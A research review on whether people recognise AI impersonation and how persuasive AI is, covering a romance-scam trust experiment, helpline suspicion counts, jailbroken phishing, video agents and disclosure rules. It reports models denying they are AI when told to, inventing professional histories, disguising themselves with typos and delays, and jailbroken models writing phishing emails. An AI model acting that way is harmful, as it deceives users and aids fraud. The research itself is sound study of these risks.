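In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger builds an emotional bond with someone over weeks of messages, then leads them to a fake investment platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from such operations, many of them survivors of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and won their trust, mostly through scripted text chat. The researchers also ran an experiment to test whether an AI could do the trust-building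 alone.

The researchers told volunteers from a university community that the study was about online communication and how people form relationships. Each volunteer would chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. One was a person with six hours of training in the scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent that wrote its messages with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers therefore knew they were in an experiment but had no hint that it involved AI.

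The agent's software hid the most obvious signs of a machine. It split long replies into short bursts, added small typos, waited before answering and went offline at night. If a participant fell silent, it could restart the conversation. The study's rules allowed only text, so participants could not verify a partner by voice or video call.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform. The 22 people who finished the week then rated how much they trusted each partner. They trusted the AI significantly more overall (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if participants trusted both equally). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and the feeling of connection (p = 0.020). The AI also scored higher on reliability, such as whether the partner would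 keep a promise, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.076).

The AI also persuaded 46% of the 22 participants to install its app (about ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (four people). Each participant received both requests, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many people agreed to both. If all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03), but if none of them did, chance could easily explain it (p = 0.18). The requests also differed, since the human partners recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity app, which it had first mentioned two days earlier in a story about helping a friend.

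The higher trust may have come from attention more than from anything specific to AI. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one called its company "almost addictive". The human partners were briefly trained university staff who chatted as part of their regular jobs. They had neither the months of practice nor the threats that drive workers in scam compounds, so an experienced scammer might have done better.

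Participants were also less free to leave than a scammer's usual targets. The daily minimum kept them replying through the early stage, when many real targets stop answering. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled still dropped out, for lack of time or interest. The trust scores leave out the people who lost interest, who would be hard to defraud.

### Doubts during the week and answers afterwards

Some participants had doubts about the AI during the week, usually because it knew so much. One asked whether his or her partner was using AI to write his answers. The agent replied that he was typing between work projects, and the participant believed him. When the agent forgot someone's name or introduced itself a second time, participants accepted the excuse that it was forgetful. Gressel and colleagues report that nearly everyone who had doubts decided that the partner was human.

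After the trust survey, the researchers told participants that one of their two partners had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. Gressel and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome see earlier events as clear signs of it.

The correct answers can't be explained by hindsight, though it can explain why the signs seemed obvious afterwards, because the participants did not yet know which partner was the AI when they answered. People who had noticed no difference would have been right about half the time, and the chance of getting at least 20 out of 22 by guessing is less than one in 10,000. By the forced-choice formula, 91% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9, though a cautious estimate from such a small sample could be as low as 0.8. The participants had picked up on real differences between their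 partners without concluding that one was an AI.

Signal detection theory can account for both results. Someone with a d′ of 1.9 who thinks there is a 1% chance that a given partner is an AI would be right most often with a criterion of about 2.4, but would then catch only 7% of AIs. Once that person learns that exactly one of two partners is an AI, the criterion no longer matters, and with the same d′ they would answer correctly 91% of the time.

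However, the wording of the reveal may have helped some participants identify the AI. It described the AI as designed to build trust and mentioned romance-baiting scams, a description that fits an unusually attentive partner better than a person who chats as part of the job. Telling participants only that one partner was an AI would have been a cleaner test.

### How often people ask

Gressel and colleagues do not count how many participants voiced their doubts. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) provide a count in *Are you an AI?*, a far larger study of 75,777 WhatsApp conversations between clients and counselors at a crisis helpline in India. All the counselors were human, and the helpline did not allow them to use AI during chats. The researchers used a language model to search for conversations in which a client explicitly asked whether they were talking to a bot, an AI or an automated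 system.

It found 1,157, or 1.5% of the total. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Since no AI was present, nearly all of these suspicions were false alarms. The exceptions would be cases where a counselor secretly used AI, or where the client was reacting to the automated messages, labeled as automated, that opened many of the conversations.

This figure measures how often people ask, not how often they would detect an AI. It combines the first two steps in the chain from suspicion to verdict. The count leaves out clients who wondered but didn't ask, and those who asked only "Are you real?", which the researchers considered too ambiguous. The rate could be higher with an AI counselor if the AI gave people more reason to ask. If the rate were the same, a client's asking would not be evidence that the counselor was an AI.

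Jones and Bergen's judges asked outright whether they were talking to an AI in 19% of games, about 13 times the helpline's average. Much of that gap is probably because the judges were told to find a machine, although people in a crisis also have more urgent things to discuss than people playing a game.

Even if doubt is rare in any one conversation, many people can experience it at some point. In a survey for *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, 62.6% of 503 British adults said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Most of their examples came from customer service. If every conversation carried an independent 1.5% chance of doubt, about 65 conversations would produce that share.

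The threefold rise at the helpline bears on the disagreement between Levine and Street over whether people need a trigger to suspect an AI. In about half of the 1,157 conversations, Shah and colleagues found no clear trigger in the counselor's behavior. In the rest, the counselor had left questions unanswered, repeated phrases, written impersonally or replied slowly. That pattern fits Street's account somewhat better than Levine's, but the trigger labels are not very reliable. Trained human annotators often disagreed about them, and the language model did only slightly better. Changes in the helpline's workload or clients could also have contributed to the rise.

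Counselors reassured the client in 84% of these cases, with messages such as "I am a real person." Of the reassured clients, 55% became less suspicious and 28% moved on to something else. When counselors avoided the question, about half of the clients kept pressing, became hostile or left. The counselors were telling the truth, but clients took their word for it, just as participants in the romance-baiting experiment accepted the AI's excuses.

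### Exams, social networks and emails

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe and colleagues submitted answers written by GPT-4 to unsupervised exams at the University of Reading, under the names of 33 invented students. The markers did not know about the experiment. They failed to flag 94% of the AI submissions, even though examiners have a professional reason to look for cheating. On average, the AI submissions earned better grades than those of real students. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

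Researchers who study AI accounts on social networks do not always tell people that the accounts are there. For *LLMs Among Us* (2024), Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner put bots and volunteers on a private Mastodon network and told the volunteers that both were present. The volunteers correctly identified other accounts only 42% of the time. Reddit users in a covert experiment, by contrast, did not know they were debating AI accounts.

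Researchers have also sent AI-written phishing emails to people who did not expect them. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), 108 people from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California volunteered for a behavioral study on emails. Each then received one to three phishing emails that the researchers had obtained by getting around AI models' safety rules. The emails deceived about 11% of the volunteers. A click took the person straight to a page that explained the study.

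This is one of the few trials to measure what unwarned people did rather than what they said they would do. But it had no group that received phishing emails written by humans, so it can't show whether AI made the emails more dangerous. Agreeing to a study on emails may also have made some volunteers more careful, or more willing to click on anything that seemed to be part of the study.

Two newer experiments used spear phishing, which attackers tailor to a particular person, but they asked participants to rate the emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) did not tell its 70 online participants that the study was about AI-written phishing, and asked them how suspicious each email seemed. Those who saw real spear-phishing emails from past attacks rated them 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless emails, while those who saw AI-written ones rated them 0.36 points less suspicious than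 harmless emails. In the Turing tests, judges similarly took GPT-4.5 for a human more often than they did the real people.

In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants judged AI-written spear-phishing messages and said they would open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 responses. The most personalized messages scored 7.6 points higher than the least personalized on a 100-point scale of how convincing they were. The 36.9% measures what participants said they would do, so it does not contradict the much lower figure for the older volunteers. People sorting through real email may never open a message they would find convincing if a researcher showed it to them.

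### Video calls

One study seems to show that people recognize an AI almost at once, even without being warned. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026), 200 online workers joined a video call of at least ten minutes with what the instructions called a study representative. The consent form said the research was about how people experience structured video calls. The representative was an AI with a synthetic face and voice, instructed to act human and never mention AI. When asked afterwards how long they had taken to realize this, 80.5% of participants said less than ten seconds, and 1% said they had never realized.

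These figures deserve more suspicion than the 20 correct answers in the romance-baiting study. The researchers told participants that they had been talking to an AI before asking how long it took them to realize it, "if at all". Participants no longer had to identify the AI, so hindsight bias can fully affect their answers. Some may also have been embarrassed to say they had been fooled. The answers were not always consistent either. One person who reported needing more than five minutes wrote that the mouth and face had given the agent away "from the very beginning".

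The study had no comparison group that talked to a human, so its false alarm rate is unknown. That rate is the share of people who would have claimed to recognize a real representative as an AI if the researchers had told them it was one.

Still, the clues participants described were real. They most often mentioned unnatural movement, followed by the voice and facial expressions. The agents also took 3.8 seconds on average to respond, while people talking face to face in English usually take about a quarter of a second. Most participants plausibly noticed something wrong quickly, even if "less than ten seconds" is an exaggeration. They had a reason to carry on, since leaving early could have cost them their payment.

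The medium probably explains the difference from the romance-baiting study. A text agent can hide a delay by appearing to be busy, and it has no face to move strangely. Video agents are improving quickly, so this human advantage may not last. Barrington and colleagues have released the transcripts, which offer a better measure than the survey because other researchers could count how many participants brought up AI during the call, before anyone had told them about it.

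The table compares how the subject of AI or fraud first came up in each study with unwarned participants.

| Study | What people had been told | What first raised the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | Study of online relationships, with two partners from the study team | Their own doubts, then the reveal |
| Shah and colleagues | Nothing, as ordinary helpline clients | Their own doubts, perhaps prompted by automated opening messages |
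| Scarfe and colleagues | Nothing, as examiners doing their normal work | Their own doubts |
| *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* | Behavioral study on emails | Their own doubts, or the page that opened after a click |
| *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* | Study that did not mention AI-written phishing | A request to rate how suspicious each email was |
| Barrington and colleagues | Study of structured video calls | The announcement that they had talked to an AI |

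People rarely raised the subject of AI when they had to do so themselves and researchers could count how often they did. They raised it in 1.5% of helpline conversations and for about 6% of AI exam submissions. The 99% figure for video calls comes from the study that told participants the answer before asking them.

### Asking "are you an AI?"

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disclosure By Design* that AI models should always identify themselves as AI when a user asks directly. This safeguard is appealing because asking requires no skill and is possible in any conversation. A company that uses a model in its own product can leave out an on-screen label, but it would have a harder time removing disclosure that developers had built into the model. People who enjoy role-play could continue undisturbed until they chose to ask.

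Developers have adopted similar rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies mostly on the model's judgment, but it includes the explicit instruction to "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. This applies even when Claude is playing an AI character with another name. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) includes honesty and transparency among the five values that guide its models.

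The word "sincerely" means the model has to judge whether the user wants a true answer. A user who asks a fictional sea captain whether he is human may want the story to continue, while someone who asks a dating match the same question probably wants the truth. Some of the questions that Gressel and colleagues tested were hard to read as anything but sincere. In one, the user said they were not comfortable talking to an AI pretending to be human, then asked whether they were talking to one.

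The researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five such questions, 20 times each, with every model running on the romance agent's instructions. The models did not admit to being an AI in any of the 300 answers. One sentence telling them not to reveal this was enough to override their training.

Newer tests show how much a model's instructions affect whether it says it is an AI. Gausen and colleagues tested six models in text conversations. *RealityTest* compared 17 text models and six speech models, then varied the instructions for the three best of each kind. The table shows how often the models said they were AIs when someone asked directly.

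| Instructions to the model | Gausen and colleagues | *RealityTest*, best models |
|---|---|---|
| No role | Almost 100% for most models | 75–91% |
| Play a role | Under 50% for most models | 52–78% |
| Never say you are an AI | Under 1.5% | 3–27% |

In the wider comparison, the models played roles such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instruction about whether to disclose that they were AIs. The text models admitted to being AIs in between 8% and 92% of answers. Admissions were much less common in scam scenarios, where users would most need the truth, than in customer service. Claude Opus 4.6 admitted it almost 90% of the time without a role, but less than 5% of the time after a one-sentence instruction to hide it. *RealityTest* collected its questions in April 2026, three months after Anthropic's constitution came out, so publishing a rule had not been enough to make the model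 follow it. The latest models may follow such rules better, but a scammer can choose an older model or one with downloadable weights.

These rates determine how much evidence a claim to be human provides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten partners on a dating site is an AI and every human answers truthfully. If the AIs admit what they are 75% of the time when asked, a partner who claims to be human has a 2.7% chance of being an AI. If they admit it 3% of the time, the chance is 9.7%, barely lower than the 10% before the user asked. Users who relax after hearing the claim, as many helpline clients did after reassurance, would have been safer not asking.

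Even an AI that always admits to being an AI when asked protects only the people who ask. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of kidnapping scams in which a cloned voice imitates a relative. If people asked an AI what it was as often as helpline clients asked their counselors in March 2025, an honest AI would identify itself in 2.6% of conversations. An AI that admitted it 3% of the time when asked would do so in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

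Suspicious people also often avoid asking directly. *RealityTest* gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% of the responses contained a direct question. In others, people asked about the partner's life, requested something like a video call, or tried to trick an AI into revealing itself. Another 37% contained no clear attempt to find out, partly because some people misunderstood the task. Direct questions were rarer in dating scenarios, probably because they could offend a real match.

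Casual users who suspect nothing may still ask ordinary questions that an AI cannot answer honestly without revealing that it is an AI. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open-weight models how they had acquired their knowledge, along with three other questions about their expertise. Without a professional role, the models acknowledged being AIs in at least 99.8% of answers. With roles such as neurosurgeon or financial advisor, the rate fell to 36.2%. Models in the neurosurgeon role acknowledged it in 3.8% of answers to the first question, and some models invented a history of medical school and years of surgical training.

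Instructions can also improve honesty. When Diep told models playing neurosurgeons to answer honestly if asked about their true nature, the rate at which they acknowledged being AI rose from 22.7% to 66.6% across all four questions. But this depends on the person who sets up the AI wanting it to be honest. When Gausen and colleagues put a similar sentence before instructions to hide the AI's identity, the models still disclosed it less than 25% of the time.

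Checks that do not depend on the AI's honesty are safer, but scammers have prepared for some of them. Gressel and colleagues suggest setting tasks that people do better than language models, such as certain kinds of counting or spatial reasoning, though there may be fewer such tasks as models improve. A target can also ask for a video call, but the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that scam operations routinely respond with a brief call in which software replaces the caller's face.

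## Persuasion of paid participants in experiments

An AI can change someone's mind without passing for a human, so whether people recognize it as an AI may matter less for persuasion than for impersonation. Researchers have studied AI persuasion mostly with paid participants, who read or chat because it is their task.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In the standard experiment, participants rate how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talk with an AI that argues for it, and then rate it again. A control group gives the same ratings but talks with an AI about something unrelated. For example, if both groups start at an average of 50, and the first group ends at 62 and the control group at 51, the persuasive effect is 62 − 51 = 11 points. Without the control group, researchers would also count the one point by which ratings drift when people answer the same question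 twice. An average effect of 11 points could mean that everyone shifted by 11 points, or that a fifth of the participants shifted by 55 and the rest didn't move.

Paid participants have to start the conversation and see the AI's arguments, but they don't always have to continue to the end. Some researchers pay them in full after two exchanges, and most participants choose to continue. A later section covers how many people start such conversations and see the arguments without being paid.

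*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, which involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, while reading a 200-word message it had written moved them by 6.1.

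Hackenburg and colleagues then tested what makes a model persuasive. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point. In a simulated worst case, which combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate. The inaccuracies were probably a by-product, because a model told to make up information was no more persuasive.

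Other researchers have only partly confirmed the advantage of facts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same fact-based prompt with newer models. In their first experiment, it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive and had little effect on the other models. They also found that chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the typical conversation had seven exchanges and more than 600 words from the chatbot. Exposure that participants can't skip favors the longer format.

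### AI against expert human persuaders

Early comparisons found little difference between AI and human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Most of these studies used GPT-3 or GPT-4, and few of the human persuaders had special skills or much reason to try hard.

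Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave the human persuaders a much better chance. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with a human or an AI, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. Another group had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. A third group were professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

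| Persuader | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During the coaching, debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

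The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. Under the limit, the number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims changed opinions more. The researchers limited speed and length together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

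The limits raised participants' ratings of how human-like the AI was by 7.5 points out of 100, but lowered its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. A campaign that slowed its AI down to disguise it, as Jones and Bergen did in their Turing tests, would therefore lose much of the advantage of using one, at least in a single short conversation about policy. It would still save on staff, and in a romance scam the AI has weeks to persuade its target.

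Participants were also poor at noticing when a persuader was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. They could not look anything up through the chat. Like casual users, they had no particular reason to suspect a lie, but they were far more attentive than most people would be to a stranger's political messages.

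### Candidates, petitions and donations

People hold firmer views on presidential candidates than on most policies. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate before elections in the US, Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the US experiment had 2,306 participants, who rated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris and then talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two candidates.

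Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Harris after talking with a pro-Harris chatbot, and Harris supporters moved more than two points toward Trump after talking with a pro-Trump one. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, say the shift among Trump supporters was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in earlier experiments. The comparison is rough because, as Chen and colleagues point out, those advertisements had different audiences and settings.

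One of the journal's referees objected to Lin and colleagues' paper that a shift of a few points on a rating scale may not change any votes, noting that a supporter gives up nothing by moving from 100 to 98. To measure what people do, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organization.

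A conversation with an AI raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, it also increased donations to the organization by 4.9% of participants' bonus. These effects are large, but the methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies.

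Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing in either experiment. However, with only eight strategies to compare, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. It is more informative that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the increase in signatures came mostly from people who already had. The AI seems to have persuaded the first group and mobilized the second. An evaluation that measures only opinions would miss the effect on the second group, who had little reason to change their opinions.

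The final experiment in the contest with human persuaders also used real money. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, and Hackenburg and colleagues had not limited how fast or how much it wrote. The sums were small, and a person who gives away part of an unexpected £1 may be much more careful with a monthly donation from their own account.

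### Knowing that the source is an AI

The participants in most of these experiments had little reason to resist. Hölbling and colleagues describe the persuasion knowledge model, in which people who recognize a message as an attempt to persuade them may resist or reinterpret it. Alert participants could recognize that the source is an AI, that it has an aim or a bias, and that a wrong answer will have consequences for them. Experiments suggest that recognizing the source as an AI matters least of the three.

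Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans messages that GPT-4o had written in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message and another that a human policy expert had. A third group saw no label. In the first group, 94.6% believed the label, but it made no significant difference to how much their views changed. On average, support for the policies rose by 9.74 points.

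Given the margin of error, the AI label might have lowered the effect by up to 1.7 points compared with no label, or less than a fifth of the total. Without a label, 31% of participants already thought that an AI had written the message, so the label would have added no information for people like them. The word "expert" may also have offset some distrust. Older participants, however, reacted about 3 points less favorably to the AI label than to the human one.

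Some other studies have found that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which participants judged arguments with an AI label to be significantly less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. Those participants gave their opinion of the arguments, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds. People may say they think less of an AI's argument and still accept its conclusion. This would explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all, because the studies also differ in topics and labels.

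Viewers can be influenced by a video even when they know it is fake. In three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people, Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. Some participants first read an explicit warning that the video was a deepfake. The confession still influenced many of them when they judged the person's guilt, including people who believed the warning. Participants knew almost nothing else about the person, so they may have found it hard to judge guilt without relying on the video.

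*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* also reports only a modest effect from a warning, even though the warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video. On a social network, a small label beside a video would be easier to miss. The earlier experiments on warnings measured whether people could identify a fake. These results show that people who correctly identify a fake can still be influenced by its content.

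### Knowing about an aim or a bias

Lin and colleagues' participants knew that they were talking with an AI and, according to Nature Asia, that it would try to persuade them. Their opinions still shifted. Knowing this may have reduced the effect, but all participants had this information, so the reduction can't be measured. For the same reason, it can't explain why Canadians and Poles moved much further than Americans. Americans probably moved less because they had already heard most of the arguments about Trump and Harris. Scientific American reports that the largest shift came from a smaller US experiment in which 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

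A warning can have more effect if it gives people a specific reason for distrust. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT tried to correct the belief, some participants read that its training data favored the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning also showed a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

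Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it still fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The milder version reduced persuasion by 23%, and a message that mentioned bias without naming a side reduced it significantly less. In the transcripts, participants who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, so they behaved a little more like adversarial judges.

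It is unclear whether this resistance would protect anyone. The AI argued for the position that most economists consider correct, so the warning made people more likely to keep a mistaken belief. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test a chatbot that argued for a false position. In a study by Ternovski and colleagues, warnings about deepfakes made viewers distrust real and fake videos about equally. A warning about political bias could also make people distrust a chatbot whether or not its claims are true.

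### Having a stake in being right

Researchers need questions with correct answers to test whether alert people resist false arguments in particular. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Most of them chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who earned a bonus for persuading them. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. They told quiz-takers that their partner could be a human or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

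People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers. Payment and a general warning therefore did not prevent a 2024 model from misleading people.

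The quiz-takers showed some ability to resist bad advice. Claude's good advice corrected about 41% of the answers they would have gotten wrong on their own (12.2 of 29.8 percentage points), while its bad advice turned about 22% of their would-be right answers into wrong ones (15.1 of 70.2). But with equal shares of good and bad advice, overall accuracy would have been about 69%, slightly worse than working alone, so talking to Claude would have helped only if it was honest more often than not.

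Resistance also grew with experience. On the first question, quiz-takers followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about a point with each further question. The rate at which they followed Claude fell by 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. This suggests that they were getting better at recognizing bad advice, not just more suspicious of all advice, through practice that a person who asks a chatbot a single question doesn't get.

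Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did better than humans partly because it made more claims with extreme confidence. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this explanation in their contest between AI and human persuaders, where the AI used fewer words expressing that confidence than the humans and still won. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where people choose between two answers and often don't know which is right.

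The table compares what participants knew in each experiment.

| Experiment | Knew the source was an AI | Knew of an aim or bias | Paid to be right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders | No information | No information | No | AI moved opinions by about 13 points |
| Gallegos and colleagues | One group, from a label | No information | No | Label made no significant difference |
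| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Shifts of about 2 to 10 points |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Yes | Half, from a warning | No | Warning cut persuasion by 23% to 28% |
| Liu and colleagues | As a possibility | As a possibility | Yes | Bad advice cut accuracy by 15 points |

The experiments differ too much in topic and format to compare their effect sizes. Only Gallegos and colleagues, and DiGiuseppe and Robison, varied what participants knew while holding the rest fixed, and none of the experiments in the table varied the payment for being right. A larger reward might make people check an AI's claims more carefully, but Liu and colleagues' quiz-takers could not have checked much, because the rules banned web searches and other AI tools.

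### Whether participants say what researchers want to hear

Participants may try to please the researchers in any of the experiments that rely on ratings. Someone who rates a policy, hears nine minutes of arguments for it and then sees the same question again can easily guess what the experiment is about. The control group talked about something else and had no such hint. If people raised their ratings out of politeness, the resulting difference between the groups would look like persuasion.

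This objection doesn't easily explain why some persuaders moved people more than others. People who talked with a debater could guess the purpose of the experiment as easily as people who talked with an AI, yet the AI moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Politeness also doesn't explain why the AI lost its lead when it had to write more slowly and briefly. In the quiz, wrong answers cost participants money, and they had no reason to think the researchers wanted them to answer wrongly.

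The petitions and donations are stronger evidence than ratings, because participants gave up their email address or part of their bonus. Some may have wanted to look generous because they were in a study, but the people who talked with canvassers were also in the study and gave about 15 pence less.

Follow-up surveys also test whether participants were only being polite, since people are unlikely to keep up a polite answer for months. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. According to a referee's summary of Lin and colleagues' results, about a third of the effect on preferences between Trump and Harris remained after the same period.

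Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up in September 2026, contacting people who had talked with the AI, a debater, a canvasser or a layperson five to ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Because some of the AI's effect remained, politeness can't explain all of the original change. But the follow-up can't show how much of the 11 points lost was real persuasion that wore off and how much was never sincere.

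The effect on donations did not last. About four and a half months after the conversations about Save the Children, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked how much they wanted to donate. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the amount.

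## Persuasion of people who are free to ignore it

The participants in these experiments had agreed to hold a conversation for pay. Outside a study, people can ignore a message and look at something else on their phones, and a message they never read cannot persuade them. Inattentive people are therefore harder to persuade, even though they are easier to fool about who is speaking.

### Reach times effect

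A campaign's effect on everyone it targets is the product of two quantities:

average effect = reach × effect on those reached

If half of the targeted people read a message and it moves those readers by 4 points, the average effect across everyone targeted is 0.5 × 4 = 2 points. Paid participants in experiments are a captive audience and nearly all of them read the message, so these experiments measure only the effect on readers.

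*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) argues that researchers have concentrated on persuasiveness, the less important factor. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Suppose a typical post reaches 1,000 people and moves each by 1 point. A post three times as persuasive with the same reach would have three times the total effect, while a post of ordinary persuasiveness that reached 100,000 people would have a hundred times the effect.

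Conversations with AI fit this argument fairly well. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking with GPT-4o moved opinions about one and a half times as far as reading a short message it had written. Conversations would therefore have a larger total effect only if they attracted more than about two-thirds as many people as the message. That seems unlikely, since reading 200 words takes about a minute and the average conversation lasted nine. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, because it is unclear whether people will keep up demanding political discussions with an AI unpaid.

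Long conversations full of facts are among the most persuasive formats, but they take the most effort for people with little interest in politics. A campaign that shortens its messages to get more replies may have less effect on each person who replies.

### AI texting in Wisconsin

In the spring of 2026, before an election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, a campaign group called Defend Our Courts used AI to text voters it had identified as undecided. The group supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the bot introduced itself in one message as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. The software came from a startup, Convos, and drew its answers from material that Defend Our Courts supplied. The recipients were casual users, but those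 who read this message knew they would be talking to a machine.

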